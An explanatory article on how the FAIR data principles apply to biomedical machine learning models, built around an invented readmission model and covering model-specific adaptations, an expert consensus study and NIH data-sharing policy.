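# Making machine learning in biomedical research FAIR: what the principles require of data, models and their documentation

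## The FAIR principles and the parts of a machine learning project

The FAIR principles are fifteen short statements about how to publish research data so that other people and their software can reuse it. The letters stand for findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and programs) and reusable. Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues first formally published the principles in 2016, in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship* (*Scientific Data*). The 53 authors came from universities, publishers, industry and the US National Institutes of Health. According to Nature's *How FAIR data are helping to build trust in science* (2026), the article has around 16,000 citations, and governments, funders and publishers around the world ask for data in FAIR form. In *A decade of open data*, a Springer Nature webinar report, Mark Hahnel says 20%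 of researchers have never heard of FAIR, down from around 60%.

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to example data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote. In biomedicine, such models predict protein structures, analyse scans and estimate patients' risks. Wilkinson and colleagues meant the FAIR principles to cover data and the algorithms, tools and workflows behind it. But the principles are worded for data, and *FAIR for AI* (Huerta, Blaiszik and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers have had to reinterpret them for software and, more recently, for models.

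### Why the principles put software first

Participants at a workshop in Leiden drafted the FAIR principles in 2014, and a working group from FORCE11, a community concerned with scholarly communication, then refined them. Biology already had well-kept archives for particular kinds of data, such as GenBank for gene sequences. But much of the data laboratories produce fits none of these archives and goes to general-purpose repositories such as Zenodo or Figshare, which accept a wide range of formats and require little description.

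Wilkinson and colleagues describe a researcher who has measured how a disease-causing microbe processes its RNA and wants to compare the results with other people's. No specialised archive exists for such data, so the researcher has to guess where to look. The researcher must then find out whether the repository recorded the species, tissue and conditions of each experiment, whether the files will merge with the local ones, whether the licence allows it, and whom to cite. Gathering data for a question like this often takes weeks or months of specialist work. They argue that the technology to do better already existed, and that the problem was a lack of care in creating and preserving the data.

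The FAIR principles emphasise software because researchers use programs to search thousands of repositories, which no person could do alone. A person can often work out what a file contains from the layout of a web page or a stray note, but programs lack that intuition. Wilkinson and colleagues want a program that encounters an unfamiliar dataset to be able to identify its type, decide whether it is useful for the task, determine whether licence and consent permit its use, and then act. They treat this ability as a matter of degree. A program may recognise a file's type but fail to read it, or read it but have no way to tell whether the licence allows its use. The second failure is arguably worse, because nothing stops the program from using the file anyway.

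Most of the principles therefore concern metadata, meaning structured information about a dataset or model, such as its author, version, licence and origin. Metadata must be machine-readable, so that software can find and use each piece of information without a person interpreting it. The principles also rely on persistent identifiers, such as DOIs, which are names that keep leading to a digital object or its record when web addresses change.

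The table puts all fifteen principles in plain words, with an example of each for an imagined dataset of hospital admissions. The exact wording is on GO FAIR's *FAIR Principles* page, which *Addendum* (Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues, 2019) gives as the current address.

| Code | What the principle asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Give data and metadata a globally unique, persistent identifier | The dataset has a DOI |
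| F2 | Describe the data with rich metadata | The record names the hospitals, years and patient group |
| F3 | State the data's identifier inside the metadata | The record contains the DOI, even if the files sit elsewhere |
| F4 | Register data and metadata in a searchable resource | A catalogue search for "heart failure" finds the record |
| A1 | Make data and metadata retrievable by identifier through a standard protocol | The DOI opens the record over the ordinary web |
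| A1.1 | Use a protocol that is open, free and available for anyone to implement | Nobody has to buy special software |
| A1.2 | Use a protocol that allows checks on identity and permission, where necessary | Approved researchers log in to reach the files |
| A2 | Keep the metadata accessible when the data are gone | The hospital withdraws the files and the record stays |
| I1 | Use a formal, shared and widely applicable language for representing knowledge | The record is in RDF, a structured web format, instead of free text |
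| I2 | Use vocabularies that are themselves FAIR | Diagnoses carry codes from a published, documented vocabulary |
| I3 | Link to other data and say what each link means | The record says "derived from" a named registry |
| R1 | Describe data and metadata with many accurate, relevant attributes | The record gives the unit and method of each measurement |
| R1.1 | Attach a clear, accessible licence | The record states who may use the data and for what |
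| R1.2 | Attach detailed provenance: where the data came from and what people did to them | The record lists the source systems and each cleaning step |
| R1.3 | Meet the standards of the research field | The files follow a format common in hospital research |

The left-hand columns don't name any file formats or products. Wilkinson and colleagues state that the principles are neither a standard nor a specification, and that data providers may adopt them step by step and in any combination. RDMkit's *Machine learning*, a guide from the European life-science network ELIXIR, calls FAIR an aspirational guideline. Barend Mons, the molecular biologist who conceived the initiative, concedes in Nature that general principles cannot settle the specifics of every application. A dataset can be more or less FAIR, so the claim that it "is FAIR" gives a reader little information unless it specifies which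 principles the dataset meets and how.

### Open, correct and unbiased data

FAIR data need not be open, that is, available for anyone to obtain and use. *Cloudy, increasingly FAIR*, a follow-up by several of the 2016 authors, was written partly to correct the belief that FAIR means open. It explains that the A stands for accessible under well-defined conditions, and it accepts privacy, national security and competitiveness as legitimate reasons to withhold data. The conditions must be clear, with a described route to access, manual or automatic, and a licence, preferably a machine-readable one. A hospital can thus withhold its patient records but publish a full description of them and the rules for applying to see them, and still achieve what Wilkinson and colleagues call a high degree of FAIRness. The follow-up also holds, however, that FAIRness is greatest when data are open. Open data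 need not be FAIR either, as *Understanding the provenance and quality of methods is essential for responsible reuse* points out. For example, a laboratory may post a spreadsheet that anyone can download but hardly anyone can use because it is unlabelled.

The FAIR principles do not cover whether the values in a dataset are true. R1 calls for accurate attributes, but those describe the data. A case from Kaggle, a website that hosts datasets and data competitions, shows how many studies can depend on data of doubtful accuracy. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student, was looking there for clinical datasets and found no information about where many of them had come from, as he told Retraction Watch in *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026). In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues then examined two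 of the datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, and identified 124 published papers that had used one or the other to build prediction models.

The two datasets met none of nine provenance criteria from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of what a study of a prediction model must report, according to QUT (2026), Gibson's university. Journals had by then retracted seven of the papers. According to a Nature report quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026), the values also contained oddities that real patients would not produce, and the researchers suspect fabrication. Both datasets were public and easy to find, but they failed R1.2, and asking for provenance would have raised suspicion much sooner. It would not have proved the data sound, because a fabricated dataset can have a DOI, a licence and a detailed false history. *Community-driven governance of FAIRness assessment* notes that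 some researchers want to extend FAIR to data quality and reproducibility, which implies that the present fifteen principles cover neither.

The third confusion comes from the acronym. In machine learning, fairness usually means that a model does not serve some groups of people worse than others. None of the fifteen principles concerns this. A dataset drawn almost wholly from men could satisfy every row of the table, and a model trained on it could still misjudge women's risk. Good metadata help indirectly, by letting a reader notice the imbalance before using the data. Some social scientists use another acronym, FACT, for fairness, accuracy, confidentiality and transparency. *The evolution of raw data archiving and the growth of its importance* contrasts the practical questions of sharing under FAIR with the more basic scientific ones under FACT.

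### What a project produces

The readmission model is an invented example of a biomedical machine learning project. When a patient leaves hospital after treatment for heart failure, the model is meant to estimate the chance of readmission within 30 days. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The project team has data on 48,000 admissions from two hospitals and uses 38,400 for training and 9,600 for testing. It also has data on 6,000 admissions from a third hospital, which it does not use for training.

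The team measures performance by AUROC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted than to one who was not. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The readmission model scores 0.78 on the test set, which comes from the hospitals it was trained on, and 0.71 at the third hospital, which is new to it.

Those two figures depend on everything in the next table.

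| Part | In the readmission model | What a later researcher cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Admission records as they left the hospitals' systems | Look for errors in the cleaning, or clean the data differently |
| Processed data | One row per admission, in uniform units, with gaps filled | Retrain the model on the same inputs |
| Labels | For each admission, readmitted within 30 days or not | Know exactly what the model predicts, for instance whether a planned return counts |
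| Code | Scripts that clean the data, train the model and compute a risk | Repeat the analysis or find a mistake in it |
| Software environment | The programming language and libraries, with versions | Rely on the code to run as it did for the team |
| Weights | The numbers the trees learned: where each one splits and what it adds to the risk | Use the model without training it again |
| Evaluation results | Both AUROC figures and a definition of the test admissions | Compare the model with another, or judge whether it is good enough |
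| Documents | A README, the study report and a model card, which covers purpose, training, testing and failures | Tell which patients the model suits |

Labels are easy to overlook because a wrong label looks like a right one. Researchers trained algorithms to detect stroke on a set of face photographs from Kaggle that showed people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial weakness, along with film stars and politicians. An algorithm that scores well on such data has not learned to detect stroke. Kaggle eventually removed the set for infringing intellectual property, as Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) recounts, so readers of the resulting papers no longer have the data they would need to check them. Principle A2 exists for this situation. It calls for a lasting record, from which readers could at least learn what the files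 were and why they were removed.

The best-known case of missing code is AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. DeepMind published it in *Nature* in May 2024 and offered access only through a web server, so other scientists could obtain predictions but not verify the method or build on it. According to Hunt in *Inventing the Methods Section*, more than 1,000 researchers signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind later released the code.

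Having the code is often not enough to rerun an analysis. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues, 2026) cites an attempt to rerun thousands of notebooks (files that combine code with its output) from biomedical articles, in which only 5.3% ran from beginning to end. Management research has had better results. After the journal *Management Science* began to require data and code, reviewers with access to a paper's data and software fully or largely reproduced more than 95% of the results, according to OpenAIRE's *Making sense of the FAIR principles*. Where they failed, the main causes were inaccessible data, missing code and thin documentation. Medicine may not match the 95% figure, because hospital data are harder to share than most management data, but these causes of failure involve the same parts of a project that appear in the table.

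Evaluation results need context to be useful. An AUROC of 0.78 is hard to compare with another model's 0.80 if the two teams tested on different patients. Allueva y Álava (2026), in *Benchmarking*, states more generally that without standardised assessments, researchers in biology can neither compare models effectively nor reproduce findings.

### The first release of the readmission model

The hypothetical team finishes its study and quickly publishes the model. It creates a code repository (an online folder that tracks changes to files) containing a weights file and a ten-line README, the text file that visitors see first. The release has no version number, licence or test results.

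Many real teams do no better. Sounack and colleagues used a language model to screen 3,967 studies of clinical prediction models and found that 12.2% shared their code. Of the 380 repositories they could examine, 80.5% had a README, but only 52.1% had one that explained the repository's purpose and expected outputs. The repositories included a licence in 35.3% of cases, listed the software libraries the code needs in 37.6%, and gave versions for them in 21.6%. The language model made some errors, so these percentages are approximate. They also probably overstate how well the field does, because every study in the sample cites TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI, which means its authors knew of the reporting standards. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, where two of the reviewers work, writes in OncLive's *AI-Assisted Scoping Review of Code Sharing in Clinical Prediction Model Research* (2026) that if outsiders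 cannot verify published results, clinicians, regulators and health systems have trouble judging whether a model is reliable enough for patients.

Suppose that a fourth hospital wants to try the readmission model. Its analysts can download the weights, but without a licence they have no stated permission to use them. If the team retrains the model and replaces the file without a version number, two hospitals may report results for different models under the same name. The analysts also cannot learn from the repository that the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 at the third hospital, although 0.71 is the better guide to how the model will perform on their own patients.

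## What each principle means when the object is a model

The readmission model file that the fourth hospital downloaded is hard to classify. It resembles a dataset because the model's weights are stored numbers, which a repository can hold and a DOI can identify. But it also resembles software, because theKB weights are only useful when a program applies them to a patient's record. The analysts can't tell from the weights or the program which admissions the team trained on or how it filled in missing values. To learn that, they need the workflow, the sequence of steps that led from the raw records to the weights.

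Katz, Psomopoulos and Castro argued in *Working Towards Understanding the Role of FAIR for Machine Learning* (2021) that the FAIR principles can apply to models but need some adaptation, because machine learning combines aspects of data and software. The Research Data Alliance's *RDA FAIR for Machine Learning (FAIR4ML) Case Statement* (2024), the founding document of an international interest group, also includes aspects of workflows and agrees that the principles cannot always be applied directly.

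Data and software also reach their users in different ways. Teams usually make a dataset FAIR when they deposit the finished files in an archive. *Introducing the FAIR Principles for research software* (Barker, Chue Hong and colleagues, 2022) says that for open-source software the work should ideally start during development, because other people may take the program directly from the repository where its developers are still changing it. The readmission model falls somewhere between the two, because its team publishes a fixed file but may retrain the model next year and publish another.

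*Lifecycle for FAIR Machine Learning* (Castro, Psomopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes two days of work by seven researchers on which principles apply at each stage of a project. They applied the principles for data to the training dataset, those for software to the scripts that clean it, and a third, still unsettled set to the trained model. They suggest that at the evaluation stage perhaps only the "winning" model needs to meet the principles, so a team would not have to document every candidate it tried. They also point out that some models do not run. For example, a clustering analysis, which sorts patients into groups, produces a model in their sense but no program that returns a prediction for a new patient.

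### The model as a dataset

The simplest way to apply the principles to a model is to replace "data" with "model" in the 2016 text. Akhmad, Slob and colleagues (2026) do this in *AI Model Reporting Standards in Health Care*, a review of 25 reporting standards. They treat the finished model (its weights, coefficients and whatever else it needs to run) as the data object, and the training scripts and data-processing decisions as metadata.

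All fifteen principles then apply as written, and A2 becomes quite demanding. If the two hospitals withdrew the readmission model's weights over a privacy concern, the description of how the team trained and tested the model would still have to be available.

This translation works less well for parts that people reuse separately. A training script has its own authors, versions and licence, and another team may want it for a different disease. The 38,400 training admissions may be used for several models. Both need their own identifiers and records, and may not get them if they are treated only as descriptions of the model. The 2016 wording also contains nothing about what is needed to run a program, such as versions, input formats or dependencies (the other software a program needs). Whoever writes the record has to interpret the "relevant attributes" in R1 as including them.

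Some researchers use the word "data" even more broadly. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (2026), an assessment of a physics experiment at Jefferson Lab in the United States, applies the 2016 principles to every digital product of the experiment, including software, workflows and documentation. It stresses that a scientific result also depends on the relationships among these products. For a model, the most important relationship is probably between a specific set of weights and the version of the data used to train it.

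### The model as software

A working group convened by the Research Software Alliance, FORCE11 and the Research Data Alliance released the FAIR principles for research software in 2022. Barker and colleagues explain that much of the 2016 text suited software, but that software runs, consists of many components and keeps changing. *Making Biomedical Research Software FAIR* counts 17 principles in the new list and 15 in the original.

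Two of the additions, F1.1 and F1.2, call for separate identifiers for components and for versions. I1 now concerns the formats in which a program reads, writes and exchanges data, whereas the original concerned the language of the metadata. R2 calls for references to other software, such as dependencies. The heading of R distinguishes two kinds of reuse: executing the software, and understanding or modifying it.

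One of Barker and colleagues' examples is Comet, a program that searches databases for matches to mass spectrometry measurements of proteins. Its metadata are in bio.tools, a catalogue independent of the code repository, so they would remain available if the program were lost.

For the readmission model, F1.2 would prevent two hospitals from reporting results for different models under one name. But the software list has no principle for training data, which is a large gap. If the team used the same code to train a model on another hospital's admissions, that model would make different predictions, but the code's version number would be the same. Provenance, R1.2 in both lists, could cover the training data, but in the software examples it mostly means the history of the code.

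The software list drops the original I1 and I2, which covered structured language and shared vocabularies. Akhmad and colleagues argue that the list requires metadata only to be findable and accessible. This is slightly too strong, because F4 in the list requires metadata to be FAIR, though it gives no detail on how to make them interoperable.

A model's record therefore needs something from each list. In *Ten simple rules for good model-sharing practices*, Kherroubi Garcia, Erdmann and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about computational models in general. They define a model as a conceptual construct, based on theory or data and embedded in software, and they find FAIR and its adaptations applicable to some extent but "insufficient for models". Their first rule is to state what "model" means. This is good advice for the readmission team too, because a hospital that asks for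 "the model" may expect the weights alone, or the weights with the scripts that prepare a patient's record as input.

### Three early translations

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers working mostly on physics and materials published three versions of FAIR for models. Ravi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2022), in *FAIR principles for AI models with a practical application*, wrote one proposition for each letter, which a model either passes or fails:

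- **Findable:** a DOI leads to a record that defines the model uniquely, including its input and output types and software versions. With it come instructions, a small test set and the trained model.
- **Accessible:** people and programs can download the model or send data to it over a network, and its metadata remain if the model disappears.
- **Interoperable:** the model runs on different kinds of hardware, and its metadata use a common format.
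- **Reusable:** users can reproduce what the model is supposed to do, and it comes with metrics that indicate whether it suits data unlike its training data.

The team tested the propositions on a neural network that locates peaks in X-ray diffraction images of a gold sample. The dataset held 69,347 peaks, and they used 55,478 of them for training. They published three versions of the network for different software and hardware, gave each a DOI, and found that the three versions produced consistent results.

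A pass-or-fail test is easy to apply, but it doesn't show why a model failed. A model that anyone could find would still fail Findable if it lacked a test set. Accessible, by contrast, is worded so leniently that AlphaFold3 could arguably have passed it even before DeepMind released the code.

Duarte, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR AI Models in High Energy Physics*, stayed closer to the format of the earlier lists. They adapted the research software principles into a list of fifteen, leaving out the separate identifiers for components and versions. They define a model as an architecture (the structure of its calculations) and a particular set of parameters. Their I2 calls for references to the training data, and their R1.2 extends provenance to data preparation and the training process. These two principles fill the main gap in the software list. The researchers also state that a model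 cannot be FAIR unless its training dataset is. In medicine, a well-described dataset under controlled access can meet that condition.

Their demonstration, a network that identifies Higgs boson decays, led them to a less strict standard of reproducibility, because the order and precision of a computer's arithmetic can change a model's output, sometimes even on the same hardware. They ask for results that agree statistically over many cases, but allow individual predictions to differ within a set tolerance. A hospital would need to know that tolerance, since a tiny difference could move a patient across the threshold for extra follow-up.

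Huerta and colleagues merged the two definitions after a workshop at Argonne National Laboratory in June 2022. Their version keeps the DOI, the instructions and the ability to run on different hardware. It gives more weight to uncertainty metrics, which appear under both Findable and Reusable.

All three translations cover only inference, which means running a finished model on new data. Huerta and colleagues explain that another team may not be able to repeat the training even with all the code, settings and starting weights, because a different number or type of processors may require different settings. This limit is reasonable for physics on a supercomputer, but less satisfactory for the readmission model, which performs worse at the third hospital, where the analysts might well want to retrain it on local patients. Duarte and colleagues note that an extended Reusable principle could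 cover retraining.

The agreement among the three is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because they share several authors and Huerta co-wrote all three.

These lists are now mainly of historical interest. Duarte and colleagues passed theirs to the Research Data Alliance's interest group on FAIR for machine learning, which has since worked on a white paper and on FAIR4ML, a metadata schema for models. Others have turned to tools, such as the European cloud platform described in *AI4EOSC* (2025). It builds FAIR steps into model development, on the grounds that general repositories handle data provenance and licensing but are poorly suited to models that keep changing.

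No single list of principles for models has become standard. In *CALIFRAME* (2024), Shiferaw, Balaur and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty of adopting FAIR for models to scattered definitions. *From FAIR to CURE* (2025) proposes additional principles for biological models built from known mechanisms and excludes models learned from data alone. Akhmad and colleagues used the 2016 text as the standard for their 2026 review because they considered its successors insufficiently peer reviewed.

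### The ten practices of the Skills4EOSC study

Skills4EOSC, a European project on skills for open science, ran the widest consultation so far. *FAIR Principles Implementation in ML/AI* (Osmenaj, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes how it used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, receive feedback on the group's answers and then vote again. The organisers compiled 26 practices from the literature and cut them to 20 with the help of the Research Data Alliance group.

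They sent 183 personal invitations and contacted 43 AI networks. Between July and September 2024, 67 experts from 15 countries, most of them European, completed the first survey. Each expert rated every practice from 1 to 5 according to whether it belonged in a top ten. Consensus meant that at least 60% chose the same score, and a practice with consensus on 5 went straight onto the list. Six practices qualified, six were borderline and eight were dropped. In the second round, 54 of the experts voted on the borderline practices and on six new ones based on their suggestions, and four more practices reached consensus.

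The matches to the 2016 principles in this table are approximate.

| Practice | Round of consensus | Closest 2016 principle |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model a persistent identifier and put it in the metadata | 2 | F1, F3 |
| Describe the model with rich metadata | 1 | F2 |
| Make model and metadata retrievable by identifier through an open protocol | 2 | A1, A1.1, A1.2 |
| Report evaluation results in the metadata | 1 | R1, if any |
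| Document the input format, preprocessing and output format | 1 | R1, partly R1.2 |
| Use a documented, accessible and preferably common metadata format | 1 | I1, in a looser form |
| Refer to related objects such as code libraries and environments | 2 | I3 |
| Attach a clear, accessible licence | 1 | R1.1 |
| Report ethical considerations | 2 | None directly |
| Give clear instructions for deploying the model | 1 | R1, if any |

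Surprisingly, the experts needed a second vote to agree on identifiers, the subject of the first FAIR principle, but agreed on evaluation results in the first vote, even though the 2016 text never mentions them. They apparently thought first about what they would need to use somebody else's model. Deployment instructions also fit this pattern, and correspond better to the "usable" half of the software principles than to any of the fifteen original FAIR principles.

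None of the ten practices requires metadata to remain available after the model is gone (A2) or to use FAIR vocabularies (I2). Their definitions also don't mention the training data, although the explanation of one does in connection with preprocessing. A team could therefore follow all ten and still publish a model trained on data of unknown origin, like the stroke and diabetes models built on the doubtful Kaggle datasets.

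The study shows what a group of interested experts recommends, but it did not test whether models that follow the ten practices are reused more or cause fewer errors. The 60% rule is also fairly permissive, since 33 top scores were enough in the second round if all 54 people rated the practice. Only five participants came to the final online meeting in January 2025, where they discussed the need for a minimal, standardised set of metadata, among other topics.

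### Evaluation results and ethics under the 2016 text

R1 requires many accurate and relevant attributes, and a prediction model's performance is among the most relevant. Neither a person nor a program can decide whether the readmission model suits a task without its AUROC figures. On this reading, the original text already requires evaluation results, and Ravi and colleagues accordingly put performance metrics under Reusable.

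Evaluation results could reasonably be called an extension of FAIR. A model's accuracy is arguably equivalent to whether a dataset's values are true, which FAIR leaves out. An AUROC is also the outcome of an experiment on particular patients, whereas a licence or a file format belongs to the object itself. Duarte and colleagues do not include evaluation results in their fifteen principles. FAIRshake, a website for scoring digital objects, files them under R1.7, a code that does not exist in the 2016 list, and its *ML model evaluation* page describes them as a "disciplinary requirement". FAIRshake's related *FAIR for Machine Learning Models* rubric also adds codes for training data, source code and hyperparameters (settings that the developers choose before training).

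The phrase "disciplinary requirement" suggests a simpler argument based on R1.3, which calls for following the standards of the research field. In clinical prediction, TRIPOD+AI is such a standard, and it covers performance. The readmission team should therefore report its evaluation results even on a strict reading of R1. The principles do not require those results to be good. A model with an AUROC of 0.55 meets them as well as one with 0.95, provided the record gives the figure and describes the patients on whom it was measured.

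Ethical considerations are harder to derive from the 2016 text, but some do follow from it. Conditions of consent belong in the record because Wilkinson and colleagues expected a program to check whether consent permits a use. Known limitations are relevant attributes under R1. Huerta and colleagues call FAIR closely connected to ethics and expect FAIR data and models to help people identify bias.

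But the Skills4EOSC practice goes further. It expects developers to think proactively about discrimination, privacy, security and surveillance, and a team could complete every field of a FAIR record without having done so. Other groups keep the subjects apart:

- The Research Data Alliance group plans guidance on how FAIR machine learning differs from, and connects with, machine learning that is fair in the sense of unbiased.
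- Kherroubi Garcia and colleagues place the ethics of sharing outside the scope of their rules and point to a separate set, the CARE principles for Indigenous data governance, for a community's control over the use of models.
- RDMkit asks how ethical and privacy protections might affect the FAIRness of a model, a question that only makes sense if they are something other than FAIRness.

A comparison with clinical trials supports the separation. Shiferaw and colleagues matched a reporting standard for trials of AI against a set of FAIR indicators and found that none of the indicators corresponded to the standard's items on randomisation. They kept those items because a trial report needs them regardless of FAIR.

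The ethics practice is best understood in the same way, as a sensible addition to the 2016 text, apart from consent and known limitations.

### The fifteen principles applied to the readmission model

Work on other kinds of biological model offers some practical guidance. In *FAIRification of computational models in biology*, Balaur, Nickerson and colleagues (2025) adapted FAIR indicators to simulation models and tried them on five examples. They often found the metadata scattered among the model file, a web page and the publication. They recommend putting metadata in a separate file and giving every model version and every metadata file its own identifier. A separate file also makes A2 easier to meet, since a description stored only inside the weights file disappears with it. They warn that even plentiful metadata can be too general or wrong, so somebody has to judge its quality.

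Provenance may need to be recorded in more detail than the 2016 FAIR principles suggest. *AI-readiness Criteria for Biomedical Data* treats FAIR as a baseline that does not sufficiently cover the complicated histories of biomedical data. It adds "deep provenance", a machine-readable account of the inputs, software and computations behind each result.

The final table keeps the 2016 codes and applies each principle to the trained model. The model's record links to the training data and code, which are separate objects. The requirements for versions and dependencies come from the research software principles.

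| Principle | What it asks of a model | What would satisfy it for the readmission model |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | A persistent identifier for each released version | Version 1.0 has a DOI, and a retrained model gets a new one |
| F2 | A rich description of the model | The record gives the purpose, patient group, type of model and predicted outcome |
| F3 | The model's identifier inside its metadata | The metadata file contains the DOI of version 1.0 |
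| F4 | An entry in a searchable resource | A catalogue search for "heart failure readmission" finds the record |
| A1 | Retrieval by identifier through a standard protocol | The DOI opens the record, which leads to the weights or to the application procedure |
| A1.1 | An open, free protocol | An ordinary web connection is enough |
| A1.2 | Checks on identity and permission, where necessary | If the weights are under controlled access, approved users log in to download them |
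| A2 | Metadata that outlast the model | The hospitals withdraw the weights, and the record of training and testing remains |
| I1 | Metadata in a formal, shared language | Software can read the input list, output and version from a structured file |
| I2 | Vocabularies that are themselves FAIR | Diagnoses and laboratory tests carry codes from published, documented vocabularies |
| I3 | Links that state how other objects relate to the model | The record says "trained on", "tested on" and "requires", each with an identifier |
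| R1 | Many accurate, relevant attributes | The record gives input units, the meaning of the risk score, known limitations, and the AUROC of 0.78 on the test set and 0.71 at the third hospital |
| R1.1 | A clear, accessible licence | The licence states who may use the weights and code, and for what |
| R1.2 | Detailed provenance of the data and the training | The record names the source hospitals and years, the cleaning steps, the script version and the training settings |
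| R1.3 | The standards of the research field | The study report follows TRIPOD+AI, and the weights are in a format that common software for tree models can read |

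## What research funders ask for and how to plan for it

Several requirements for a FAIR readmission model depend on decisions the team makes before training. The team can record every cleaning step only if someone keeps notes from the first day, and it can license the weights only if its agreements with the hospitals allow that. Researchers with US government grants for preparing biomedical data reached a similar conclusion in NIH's *Artificial Intelligence–Readiness and Workforce Development Closeout Meeting* (2022), which says that making data FAIR and AI-ready "begins at the research planning phase". AI-ready data are documented and prepared well enough for responsible use in machine learning.

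Planning usually starts with a grant application, so a funder's questions influence what a team thinks about early. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has addressed FAIR and machine learning through strategies, grant programmes and rules. Of the steps in this table, only the 2023 policy imposes requirements on grantees in general.

| Year | Step | What it means for grantees | Models or data |
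|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | First data science plan | Sets NIH's direction | Data and tools for handling them |
| 2019 | Advisory group on AI | Recommends | Both |
| 2021 | Extra grants for AI-readiness | Pays for work | Existing data |
| 2022 | Bridge2AI | Pays for work | New data |
| 2023 | Data management and sharing policy | Binds | "Scientific data", with no mention of models |
| 2025 | Data science plan for 2025–2030 | Sets NIH's direction | Both |

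### Strategies and grants from 2018 to 2022

NIH released its first Strategic Plan for Data Science in June 2018. In it, NIH committed to the FAIR principles for the initiatives and research it supports, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges notice *NIH Releases Strategic Plan for Data Science*. The plan also covered storage, data tools, secure use and training. It guided the agency's own work and did not add requirements for grantees.

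In December 2018 NIH asked a working group of its advisory committee how it should respond to machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence Working Group Update* (Glazer and Tabak, 2019) presented the group's eight recommendations a year later. One was to develop two kinds of document for biomedical machine learning. A "datasheet" would describe a training dataset, including the people it covers, any privacy, consent or copyright issues, and its known blind spots. A model card would do the same for the trained model and describe the harm that inappropriate use could do.

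The group also proposed that NIH publish best practices, try them on existing and new datasets, and revise them. NIH would then require both documents for all grant applications and in-house projects that involve machine learning research. NIH has not added this requirement to its general application rules, and the sharing plan it introduced in 2026 has no place for either document. The requirement would have been hard to meet at the application stage, when the model does not yet exist and has no test results to report. Requiring the card with the final report would have been more practical.

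In May 2020 the NIH Common Fund, which pays for programmes that cut across the institutes, drafted a response, *Artificial Intelligence for BiomedicaL Excellence (AIBLE)* (2020). It lists the recommendation on datasheets and model cards, but all of the $160 million it proposed over seven years was for data. The money would pay for centres that set standards for datasets, tools for preparing data, supplements to existing projects, new "gold" datasets and assessments of old ones. Glazer and Tabak had given two reasons for putting data first: the working group considered the right data the best way to attract the right people, and it advised against investing in general-purpose machine learning techniques because others would do that better. These reasons are less convincing for leaving out model cards, which would document biomedical models in particular.

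NIH then offered extra money to projects that already had grants to make their existing data more AI-ready. Recipients reported at the NIH closeout meeting in autumn 2022 that the money had helped them keep skilled staff and work with people from other fields. Their main advice to newcomers was to write a data dictionary, which lists the variables in a dataset and what each one means. They also reported that collaborating with machine learning experts raised research budgets significantly, and that "datasheets are not widely used", almost three years after the working group had recommended them. Some participants thought NIH would have to mandate data sharing before reluctant researchers did more of it.

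A larger programme, Bridge to Artificial Intelligence (Bridge2AI), began in September 2022. NIH (2022) announced $130 million over four years, subject to the availability of funds. Four awards went to projects to create new datasets on subjects including the human voice, critical care, and the links between genetic pathways and cell shape. Three more awards created a Bridge Center to connect the projects and spread their methods. The data projects also had to develop standards and tools for making data FAIR. Researchers in the programme later published criteria for AI-readiness.

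According to the NIH Common Fund's *Frequently Asked Questions*, data projects in Bridge2AI's first stage could use existing models to prepare their data but could not develop new ones. Making existing data AI-ready was also outside the programme. The readmission project would have been ineligible on both counts, since it builds a model from records that hospitals already hold.

### The 2023 policy and its definition of data

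NIH (2020) published its Policy for Data Management and Sharing in October 2020, and the policy took effect on 25 January 2023. It applies to all NIH-funded research that generates scientific data, whatever the size of the grant. Applicants must submit a data management and sharing plan, which becomes a term of the award once NIH approves it. If grantees don't follow the plan, NIH may impose extra conditions, end the award or take the failure into account in later funding decisions.

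Many people who commented on NIH's draft data-sharing policy wanted a stronger commitment to sharing, but NIH decided against a uniform requirement to share all data. It expects researchers to "maximize appropriate data sharing" and accepts ethical, legal and technical reasons for limiting it. Grantees must follow their approved plans, but NIH only encourages practices consistent with the FAIR principles, so a plan does not have to meet any particular one of the fifteen.

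Whether the policy covers a trained model depends on how it defines scientific data. NIH defines this as recorded factual material that the scientific community commonly accepts as good enough to validate and replicate findings. The definition excludes laboratory notebooks, preliminary analyses, drafts of papers and physical specimens. It does not mention software or models.

The readmission team's weights may not qualify as "factual material", because they are a product of analysis. The term describes a patient's blood pressure better than the point at which a decision tree splits. The team could argue that the weights qualify because nobody can fully check the AUROC of 0.78 without them, but a hospital that wants them should not assume that the policy entitles it to them. The team's test results are more likely to qualify. A file with the predicted risk and actual outcome for each of the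 9,600 test admissions is a factual record, and others could use it to recalculate the AUROC.

NIH returned to models in early 2024 with a workshop. One aim, according to NIH's *Toward an Ethical Framework for AI in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2024), was to begin developing transparency guidelines for grantees who use or develop AI. In the workshop report, *Toward an Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical and Behavioral Research*, Hernandez-Boussard, Lee and colleagues (2024) write that the field has no documentation standards, hardly any tools to reduce the manual work and little incentive to do it, so researchers document datasets and models "inconsistently and only sporadically". Participants suggested a registry for both, similar to ClinicalTrials.gov, the public register of clinical trials. The report gives researchers options but imposes no requirements.

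NIH's data science plan for 2025–2030 is broader than its predecessor. University of Rhode Island's *NIH Strategic Plan for Data Science, 2025* lists the plan's five goals. The first is to support the sharing policy, and the third is to provide new opportunities in software, computational methods and AI. In an earlier draft, NIH called for AI approaches that are "FAIR, validated, and explainable", which comes close to asking for FAIR models.

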